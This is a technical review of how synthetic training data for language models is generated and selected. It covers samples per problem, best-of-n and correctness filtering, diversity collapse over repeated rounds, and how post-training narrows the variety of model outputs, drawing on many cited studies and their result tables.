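| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The gains were largest on hard tests. When hard problems got more answers, Llama 3 8B rose from 39.7% to 46.6% on MATH but fell from 81.7% to 81.1% on GSM8K. Guaranteeing each hard problem one correct answer, while otherwise sampling all problems equally, barely helped on MATH. For easy problems, a single generated answer added about 8 points on GSM8K when the dataset was small.

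The comparison holds the size of the training set equal, but not the computation needed to produce it. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples in all, which took around 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. Much of that time went to the few hardest problems. With a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem, over 90% of problems reached the target of 40 correct answers after only about 5 million samples in total. A developer with limited computing power could draw a few samples for every problem, use them to estimate its difficulty, and then draw more for the problems where correct answers are scarce. The correct early samples can also go into the training set.

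Wrong answers to hard problems can also be used for training. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* proposes combining wrong attempts, a prompt to reflect and a correct solution into one training text, with more wrong attempts where the teacher's errors are frequent and varied. Models trained this way consistently score higher on maths benchmarks than models trained with ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

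### Many samples from a small model

The cost of a sample depends on the size of the model that writes it. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 9 billion parameters can write three answers for the price of one from a model with 27 billion. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* compares these two options using Gemma 2 models, with either 3 answers against 1 or 30 against 10. The smaller model's data differed from the larger model's as follows:

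| | MATH, 3 against 1 | MATH, 30 against 10 | GSM8K, 3 against 1 | GSM8K, 30 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with a correct answer | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Unique correct answers per problem | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |

At the larger budget, the smaller model's lead in problems solved shrinks because both models have already solved most of the problems they can, but the smaller model's lead in unique answers keeps growing.

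The smaller model also reached right answers through wrong reasoning more often, by 7% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K. People checked only 50 solutions per model to get these figures, though an automatic check of 500 showed a similar trend.

Despite these flaws, the smaller model's data trained better models. On MATH, the 9B model improved more from its own answers than from the 27B model's, by 3.8% in relative terms at the low budget and 2% at the high one. Even the 27B model improved more from the 9B model's answers than from its own, by 5.8% and 4.3%. Models trained on the smaller model's data were also no more likely to reach right answers by wrong reasoning. When each model supplied one answer per problem, the larger model's data trained better models, so the smaller model's advantage came from the number of samples.

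A further test found that extra samples helped in two ways, by solving more problems and by providing more correct answers to each. Training on all the correct answers among 30 samples per problem from the 9B model worked best. Keeping only one correct answer per problem worked less well, and drawing only one sample per problem worked worst.

These results depended on checking the answers. Without a check, more than 65% of the Gemma answers were wrong, and training on the larger model's data worked slightly better. Two of the three models trained on unchecked answers from Flash, the cheaper of the commercial Gemini 1.5 models, did worse with 35 answers per prompt than with 5. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* attributes this to the larger number of wrong answers among the 35. That explanation is incomplete, because independent sampling should produce the same proportion of wrong answers in both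 cases.

### More questions or more answers?

A developer limited to 32,000 training examples could use 32,000 questions with one answer each or 2,000 questions with 16 answers each. New questions add new topics and methods, but someone has to find or write them, and later questions may be worse than earlier ones.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested this choice while building an open dataset for reasoning models. They fixed the training set at 31,600 examples, had DeepSeek-R1 write 1, 4 or 16 answers per question, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. They crossed this with three ways of handling repeated questions. With science questions, the average scores on eight maths, programming and science benchmarks were:

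| Repeated questions | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact copies removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Near-copies removed too | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5, so most of these differences could be chance. Still, cutting the number of questions to a sixteenth did not visibly worsen the results. Results for programming questions were similarly close, and for maths the best setting was 4 answers, while 16 came second.

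Guha and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question for their final dataset of 1.2 million examples, partly because this produces more training examples from a limited stock of good questions. Question quality mattered in their other experiments, where programming questions from the best two sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the same number of questions spread over 16 sources. They left the answers unfiltered because no filter clearly beat training on everything.

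In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that increasing the number of questions improved scores more than increasing the number of answers per question by the same proportion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on seven datasets, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and fitted the scores to the logarithms of the two numbers. The coefficient was 4.83 for questions and 2.64 for answers per question.

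This evidence is weaker than it looks. The regression estimates three numbers from seven data points, and the first four datasets all had one answer per question. Liu and colleagues rescaled both variables by their spread, so the coefficients don't measure the benefit of doubling either one. They also didn't hold the total number of examples fixed. In their last step, they kept the number of questions roughly the same and nearly doubled the number of answers, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

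Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test with a fixed number of samples in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They divided 64,000 samples from Qwen3-4B in six ways, from 500 maths problems with 128 samples each to 16,000 problems with 4 each, and trained four base models on the correct answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was almost the same for all six splits.

Yu and colleagues explain the tie by suggesting that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to reason at length using knowledge it already has, and that a few hundred problems may be enough to teach this. They support this with the finding that models trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones. If they are right, the tie may not extend to tasks where the model lacks the knowledge. The tie may also hide a loss of variety, because they measured the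 average accuracy of single answers, not pass@k.

More questions can help when they are good and cover the right subjects. In *NaturalReasoning*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) raised the number of unique questions from 500,000 to 2.8 million, and the score of a Llama 3.1 8B base model on MATH rose from 45.2% to 55.6%. The same increase with a rival dataset of only maths questions improved the MATH score but left the score on MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, almost unchanged.

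### Choosing answers that differ

*Reasoning Path Divergence* tests the choice at a much smaller scale, and measures pass@16 as well as pass@1. The training sets had 300 examples, and these results are for the hardest problems in a MATH test set:

| Training set | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 problems, 1 random answer each | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, 3 random answers each | 49.1% | 77.2% |
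| 100 problems and 3 answers each, chosen for difference | 52.6% | 79.3% |

Random answers again produced a tie. Selection helped, but it raised pass@16 by only two or three problems. Choosing two, four or five differing answers per problem gave a pass@16 between 78.0% and 79.1%, so three was not clearly the best number.

Most of the gain in pass@16 seems to have come from choosing the right problems. Selecting only the problems raised it by 1.1 points over random selection, while selecting only the answers raised it by 0.2. One reason is that the answers to many problems were too similar for selecting among them to matter much. In the pool of 1,600 candidate problems, each with at least ten answers, a language model judged that all the answers followed one strategy for 58% of the problems, so sixteen answers to one of those problems would mostly repeat the same solution.

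### Repeating the data instead

Before adding more data of either kind, a developer can train for longer on the existing data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed training at 51,200 updates. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model averaged 39% on three hard benchmarks after 32 passes over 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples.

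Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers, which it did only 24% of the time after one pass but about 89% of the time after 32. Repetition didn't reduce the variety of successes, at least as pass@k measures it. The average chance of solving a problem within 4 or 16 tries rose from 40% to 74%. But a smaller Qwen model peaked at 8 passes and then got worse.

This makes it harder to compare datasets of different sizes. If a model has not yet fully learned from its training examples, a larger set may appear to help only because training on it involves more updates.

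### Samples per problem in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a group of answers is useful only if their rewards differ. For a problem with success rate p, the chance that k samples include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

At p = 5%, this formula gives almost the same result as the coverage formula, so about 19% of groups of 4 and 56% of groups of 16 are useful. This formula is also symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a problem that the model solves 95% of the time needs equally large groups.

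*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of samples per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model and the problems. With a fixed number of processors, it recommends favouring more problems in runs of only a few training steps, and more samples per problem in longer runs.

The number of samples to draw also depends on how varied the model's answers are. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) found in *Know Thy Reasoner* that base models, which spread their answers over many approaches, tend to need more parallel samples. Aligned models vary less in approach and gained more from refining promising answers.

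## What does best-of-n selection do to the variety of the data?

Best-of-n selection can remove almost every answer that uses a less common approach, including many correct ones. How many of these it removes depends on how consistently the scorer ranks one approach above another. A correctness check usually narrows the data less, because it keeps every right answer.

### Three ways to select answers

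Suppose a model uses approach A in 80% of its samples and approach B in the other 20%. A gives the right answer 90% of the time and B 60% of the time. Of 100 samples, 84 are right, 72 from A and 12 from B.

A correctness check, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeps all 84 correct answers. A's share rises from 80% to 86% because its answers pass more often. The check multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of their success rates (0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5), and drawing more samples doesn't change this factor.

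Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers, usually as scored by a reward model, a model trained to score answers. If the reward model always scores approach A above approach B, the selected answer uses B only when all n samples do. If 20% of samples use B and n = 4, this happens with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so A makes up 99.8% of the selected answers. About 10% of the selected answers are still wrong, because this reward model scores answers by approach, regardless of correctness.

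A more accurate scorer doesn't necessarily preserve more variety. If a scorer ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but still ranked A above B when both were right, B would make up only about 0.5% of the data. If it gave all right answers the same score, with ties broken at random, B would make up about 14%, the same as under the correctness check. The loss of variety comes from how the scorer ranks right answers against each other.

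A majority vote keeps the answers with the most common final result, so it works without a reference answer. In the example, most samples are right, so a vote over many samples has the same effect as a correctness check. But on a harder problem, A might lead to the same wrong number 90% of the time while B is still right 60% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the vote would then keep 72 wrong ones, all from A, and discard B's 12 right answers.

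### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

The highest of n scores is below a given level only if all n scores are below it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this to derive the exact probability that best-of-n selects an answer y, assuming no two answers have the same score:

p_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. *BOND* (2024) describes the result as a reweighting of the original probabilities. For long texts, where any particular answer is very unlikely, selection multiplies an answer's probability by about n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹:

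| The answer outscores | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of samples | × 0.5 | × 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| 90% of samples | × 2.9 | × 3.3 | × 0.08 |
| 99% of samples | × 3.9 | × 13.8 | × 34 |

Best-of-n selection makes an answer that outscores 90% of samples about three times as likely when n = 16, but only about one-twelfth as likely when n = 64. A large n therefore removes good answers as well as poor ones.

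KL divergence gives one number for the size of the whole shift. If p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after selection, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

This is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how much selection raised each answer's probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues prove that for best-of-n

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

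The limit is 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Earlier papers commonly treated the formula as the exact value of the divergence. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely answers, where the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is more plausible for long answers than short ones.

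KL divergence can be small even when selection removes much of the variety. In the example, best-of-4 removes almost all of B, yet the divergence is just 0.21 nats if we count only which approach each answer uses, and no value of n can raise it above 0.22. The divergence is an average over the selected answers, so the missing answers hardly affect it. Swapping p and q gives them much more weight. For that direction, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats for n = 16.

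### When the scorer makes mistakes

Answers that reach the right result by wrong reasoning pass a final-answer check, and they make up a larger share of the kept data on hard problems. Suppose a model gets the right result by luck in 1% of its samples. If it also gets there by sound reasoning in 90% of samples, about 1% of the kept answers are lucky, but if sound reasoning succeeds in only 1% of samples, half of the kept answers are lucky.

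Reward models have a different weakness, which has more effect as n grows. If 1% of samples contain a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else, such as confident padding, the chance that best-of-n selects a flawed answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16 and 92% for n = 256. At n = 256, the data is both worse and less varied, because most of the selected answers share the same flaw.

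Real reward models usually have less extreme errors. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) compared best-of-n answers with baseline answers for several model sizes. The win rate first rose with n, then levelled off or fell slightly, but stayed above 50%. A lack of variety may also limit the benefit of a larger n. When *DCRM* (2025) built preference data from 8 candidates instead of 5, one benchmark score rose only from 22.4 to 23.4. The paper suggests that sampling from a single model limited the candidates' variety.

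An imperfect selector can still improve the data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a simple classifier trained on generated labels. Their selector keeps a right label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, the classifier learns perfectly as long as the share of wrong labels before selection is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

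If the share of wrong labels before selection is above a threshold, p*, wrong labels outnumber right ones in the kept data, and a model trained on that data learns the opposite of the truth. Without selection, p* is 50%. A selector that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. However, the proof assumes that the selector judges each example independently, so it does not apply to best-of-n, which compares answers with each other.

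A stronger model is not always a better selector. In Feng and colleagues' news summarisation test, training on summaries by Llama 2 worked better when Llama 2 selected them than when Llama 3 did. A model's own probabilities can also be a poor guide to quality. When a small model was asked to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, at least one of its 50 candidate answers was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly less often than its single greedy answer (20.2%).

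The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends testing whether a reward model helps by training a second model on randomly chosen answers for comparison. It notes that more samples help only if the reward model can distinguish good answers from bad.

### Choosing varied answers among the good ones

Keeping several of the best answers instead of one preserves more variety. If the scorer always ranks A above B, B makes up 1.4% of the data when the top two of four samples are kept, and 7% when the top three are kept. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes the number kept as a way to control the strength of selection, and adds that developers may also need to remove duplicates.

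Mixing selected answers with the original data can also help. *CacheRL* (2026) used GPT-5 to score 1,527 examples of an agent using software tools, and kept the 673 that scored at least 3 out of 5. The kept examples averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the original training data, partly because an earlier filter had removed examples with more than five calls. Training on the kept examples alone reduced the model's rate of tool use from 83% to 52%, and adding the original data back fixed the problem.

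Scoring examples separately cannot show whether one repeats another. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) found that selectors that scored examples this way did poorly on text-generation tasks, while selectors that also considered relationships between examples balanced value and diversity better.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) builds variety into the choice of training pairs. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training in which developers usually choose the highest-scoring answer and reject the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, instead take these steps for each prompt:

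1. They sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model.
2. They form a good group and a poor group, which hold the answers within ρ per cent of the score range from the top and from the bottom.
3. They choose the most unusual answer in the good group and reject the most typical answer in the poor group.
4. They train the model on this pair with the normal DPO method.

With ρ = 0, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. "Unusual" can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that the answer contains rare words, or that another language model judges it to be different.

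In the first test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They generated 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of different values by the number of correctly formatted answers. Averaged over the three attributes, the result was 24.1% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. Both methods used fresh samples throughout training. The comparison favors the original model, because only 45.5% of its answers had the right format and a smaller set tends to contain fewer repeats.

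In a second test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. The original Llama model then used each model's lists to write 16 one-paragraph stories per title:

| Source of the word lists | Different words in 16 stories | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 766 | 0.161 |
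| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

A looser threshold gave more variety and a lower reward. At ρ = 30%, the stories used 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's lists, and their reward was only about 2% lower. The same reward model selected the training pairs and scored the results, so the scores may not reflect flaws it tends to miss. Counting distinct words also doesn't show whether the plots were more varied.

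### Selection over repeated rounds

The effects of selection, like those of a low temperature, build up over repeated rounds. In the example, best-of-4 reduces B's share from 20% to 0.16% in the first round. If the model learned that share exactly, a second round would reduce it to less than one in 100 billion.

A correctness check reduces variety more slowly. If the model learned the selected answers perfectly, every answer would pass in the next round and the check would have no further effect. On new problems, though, A would probably still succeed more often than B. If their success rates stayed at 90% and 60%, B would fall to 3% of the kept data after five rounds.

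*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated training only on selected samples raises the average reward and shrinks the reward's variance to zero. Different approaches could remain in the data if their rewards were exactly equal, but an approach that consistently earns even slightly less than another will eventually disappear.

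Using more than one scorer can prevent that. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a process that picks one of two reward functions at random for each selection. With many candidates, selection by a reward r multiplies each answer's probability by e^r, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If A's reward is always 0.4 higher than B's, A's odds grow by a factor of about 1.5 per round, as they did under the correctness check. If a second scorer gives B the same advantage and the process uses each scorer half the time, the shares of A and B move towards 50% each.

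Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, both kinds of high-reward answer survive, in roughly the same proportions as the process uses their scorers. The proof assumes that the model learns the selected data exactly and that the two kinds don't overlap. Answers within each kind may still become more alike.

Experiments have found that variety falls as accuracy improves. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, repeatedly sampled 50 answers per problem from Mistral 7B and trained it on the correct ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to 68.9%, but both the correct and the incorrect answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. Two versions of the process that used preference training also reduced variety.

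Wu, Li and Liu also tested the first-round model on problems that later models solved but that it had failed with one greedy answer. With up to 64 samples, it solved nearly all of them, so most of the improvement came from making right answers more likely rather than from learning to solve new problems.

Selection was not the only possible cause of the narrowing, because every round sampled at T = 0.75 with p = 0.95, which narrows the data too. But variety also fell at T = 1 in an experiment by Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*. They trained Mistral 7B for nine rounds on MATH problems, with 32 samples per problem. One version kept every answer with the right final result. Another added a process reward model, which scores each step, and used the score of the weakest step. The table also shows how often 32 samples contained at least four different correct answers:

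| Training on MATH | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Four different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Final-answer check | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Final-answer check plus step scores | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

With the final-answer check alone, the model found several correct answers to more problems, but it also left more problems unsolved after 32 tries. Adding step scores reversed the increase in unsolved problems. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the final answer tends to keep responses with similar reasoning.

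The step scores made selection stricter, but they could also let wrong answers through. The rule added 1 to the step score if the final answer was right and kept every answer whose total was above zero, so a positive step score was enough. Some of the extra variety may have come from those wrong answers. Step scores also lowered pass@32 from 63.4% to 62.6% in a similar method that updated its samples less often.

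B-STaR, the method in the last row, adjusts the temperature and the selection threshold in each round. For each problem, it counts the selected answers (n) and the different correct answers among them (c), and calculates a balance score:

balance = min(c / n*, 1) · c / n

Here n* is the desired number of correct answers per problem. The score is low if there are too few correct answers or if the selected set contains many errors or copies. B-STaR tries several settings on 600 problems and uses the settings with the highest average score. In the maths run, the temperature rose from 0.5 to about 1.1, while the threshold fell slightly, from 0 to −0.1.

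Adjusting only the threshold raised pass@1 on MATH from 23.2% to 24.6%, adjusting only the temperature raised it to 25.0%, and adjusting both raised it to 27.8%. The gains were smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, where B-STaR scored 29.2% and the best alternative 28.2%.

Variety can fall without any selection, so these experiments would need a control group to measure the effect of selection alone. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own unselected text for nine rounds at T = 1. In samples of 13,000 words, the number of different words fell by 24%, but the model used the remaining words more evenly. Variety would therefore appear to fall if measured by the number of different words, but to rise under a measure that gives more weight to common words.

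### Majority votes and EVOL-RL

When a model is trained over repeated rounds using majority votes among its own answers, rewarding agreement with the majority makes minority answers rarer, so they have less chance of correcting the majority in the next round. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, call this "selection-induced diversity collapse".

TTRL is a reinforcement learning method that treats the majority answer as correct. One study of TTRL looked at problems where the majority was wrong and found that the share with at least one correct sample fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105 of training.

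Their alternative, EVOL-RL, still uses majority voting but also rewards answers for being different. It uses embeddings to compare each answer's reasoning with the others, and calculates

novelty = 1 − ½ (average similarity within the group + highest similarity to any answer)

The group is either the majority or the minority. EVOL-RL rescales novelty within each group and assigns these rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
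|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | 0.5 to 1, higher if more novel |
| Disagrees with the majority | −1 to −0.5, higher if more novel |
| Has no valid final answer | −1 |

EVOL-RL always gives a majority answer a higher reward than a minority answer, so the model can't increase its reward merely by departing from the majority. EVOL-RL also rewards higher entropy during generation and allows larger updates in favour of rare answers that receive high rewards.

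With EVOL-RL, among problems where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct sample rose from 45.3% to 55.5% over the same training steps. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of maths problems without using the answers, and tested it on AIME 2025. The table gives pass@1 first, then pass@16. Before this training, the model scored 5.5% on pass@1 and 30.0% on pass@16.

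| Training problems | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 6.8% / 28.6% | 17.5% / 39.9% |
| MATH-500 | 7.2% / 29.9% | 16.1% / 41.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% / 18.5% | 17.1% / 42.0% |

The collapse is clearest when models train on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. TTRL lowered pass@16 by 11.5 points there, while EVOL-RL raised it by 12 points.

The novelty reward explains only part of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from training on MATH-500, pass@16 on AIME 2025 fell from 41.9% to 34.8%. When they trained on AIME 2024, removing it lowered pass@16 from 42.0% to 37.4%, while removing the entropy reward lowered pass@16 to 27.8%.

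Zhou and colleagues also used a large Qwen model to check whether pairs of correct solutions took different approaches. It labeled 11.1% of pairs from the untrained model as different, compared with 22.2% after EVOL-RL. There were only 25 pairs before training and 51 after, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The same additions also helped when training used a reliable correctness check, raising pass@16 by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9 points on AIME 2025. This makes sense, because a reward for correctness alone is the same whether a model uses one correct approach or several.

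### Filtering out repetitive text

Where there is no right answer to check, developers can select for variety in the text itself. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, filters documents with an estimate of entropy that needs no language model:

H = n log₂ n / Σ Λ_i

Here n is the number of words in the document, and Λ_i is the length of the shortest run of words that starts at position i and has not appeared earlier. Repeated phrases make these runs longer, which lowers H.

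Mitchell trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own writing for six rounds. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents and then trained on 40 of them. One version chose the 40 at random, another chose those with the highest H, and a third chose those where the model's own token probabilities had the highest average entropy. The table compares the two filters with random choice after six rounds:

| Filter | Different three-word phrases | Vocabulary | Repetition |
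|---|---|---|---|
| Text entropy (H) | +42% | +30% | −19% |
| Entropy of the model's probabilities | +7% | +4% | −3% |

None of the differences in the second row was statistically significant. At the start of training, the model's own entropy depended mainly on how familiar the topic was, which may be why it was a poor guide to repetition. The text filter slowed the decline in H but did not stop it.

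Mitchell trained each version only once, so the significance tests don't show how much the results would vary if the experiment were repeated. The filter measures repetition only within each document, so it could keep 40 documents that make the same points, as long as none repeats its own phrases. It also doesn't measure quality, since a string of random words would score higher than good prose.

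## Do aligned models sample less diversely than their base models?

Given the same prompts, an aligned model usually produces answers that differ less in meaning than its base model's. Some of the lost answers were wrong or off-topic, so losing them is an improvement. But on many tasks the good answers also become more alike, which makes training data sampled from the aligned model less diverse.

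### The Olmo 3 comparison

The most detailed evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 12 checkpoints from three post-training routes. The Think route is the three-stage sequence described earlier, which starts with answers from two teacher models and produces the reasoning model. The Instruct route has the same three stages but starts from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and uses different data. It trains on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources that includes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The RL-Zero route skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

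Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt at T = 0.6 with p = 0.95. The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, programs, stories and contested questions about values. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, remained after each stage:

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
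| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in the first stage, while Instruct also lost a good deal in the second, but the two finished at similar levels. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as diverse as about 3.4 entirely different answers, and 16 from either finished model were as diverse as about 1.8. On GSM8K, the finished models scored about 1.3, so the 15 samples after the first added very little diversity.

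Wording did not narrow in the same way. As in the story-writing example given earlier, the n-gram score held steady or rose.

The Think model lost the most variety on questions about values (78%) and on TruthfulQA (79%), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Stories also became less varied, dropping from 6.9 effective answers to about 2.6, but a language model acting as judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

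RL-Zero's variety came with lower accuracy. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Diversity also varied somewhat with the kind of reward. Rewards for following instructions preserved 99% of the base model's diversity, while rewards for working programs preserved 88%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think model's answers so similar to one another. When they made the model skip the reasoning, its answers stayed just as similar on almost every task, though its stories became slightly more varied. Accuracy on the checkable tasks fell by 8% to 32%.

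Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, which probably understates its variety because its recommended temperature is 1. They also compared only the final answers of the reasoning models, so developers who train on the reasoning as well would need to measure its variety separately.

### Other comparisons

The gap appears to grow with model size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, its genre and the main character's name. Larger base models produced a wider spread of labels than smaller ones, while larger instruct models produced a narrower spread under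 ordinary prompting.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies with similar findings. In one, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model built from people's preferences, made the summaries less varied in wording and meaning than supervised fine-tuning alone did.

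In a direct comparison by West and Potts (2025), aligned models did worse than base models on tasks that call for unpredictable output, as Fortier, Chen and West note in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026).

In an extreme example, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when prompted to choose uniformly at random. On some prompts, the top option's logit was more than 14 above the competing option's, which makes the top option over a million times as likely at T = 1 and still about 1,100 times as likely at T = 2.

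*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds exceptions for some models and datasets, where the outputs are more varied than the data the model is supposed to match.

### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of repetition in answers to open-ended questions, which have more than one right answer. The study took about 26,000 such questions from real chatbot conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each question 50 times at T = 1 with p = 0.9. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a question was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

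Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Pooling answers from several models may therefore add less variety than expected from the number of models, although pooling did help in the GSM8K experiments by Yuan and colleagues.

The study by Jiang and colleagues is weaker evidence than the Olmo study on how base and aligned models differ, because they did not follow models from pretraining through post-training and they leave the cause of the repetition open.

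The size of the effect is also in dispute. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even if they express different ideas. They therefore looked for pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify the ideas.

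Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so some real repetition remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original models included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people today would do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left them out of the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

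A comparison with older human writing avoids that problem. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, took ten reader reviews for each of 742 books and had models review the same books. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the readers' average scores for books ranged across the whole scale, while Llama 2's chat model averaged above 0.85 for most books. GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems also used a narrower range of algorithms than people's did. In programming, however, the narrowing favoured correct and efficient code.

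### How much of the loss is the removal of errors?

When a model stops giving bad answers, its output will look less varied even if it loses nothing of value. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this explains most of the apparent loss of diversity after alignment. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 contested questions and 50 open-ended ones, drawing five answers to each.

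On the contested questions, the overlap in vocabulary between answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. But the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated them much more helpful (4.78 out of 5, against 2.21). The base model mostly argued for yes or for no, whereas the chat model mostly presented both sides. On the open-ended questions, base-model answers with content that the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment filters out poor content and combines several answers into one.

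This is a good defence of aligned models as assistants, but it is less reassuring for training data, because a maths solution or a story cannot easily contain three alternatives the way a survey of opinions can. Longer answers also tend to share more common words, which may explain part of the rise in overlap.

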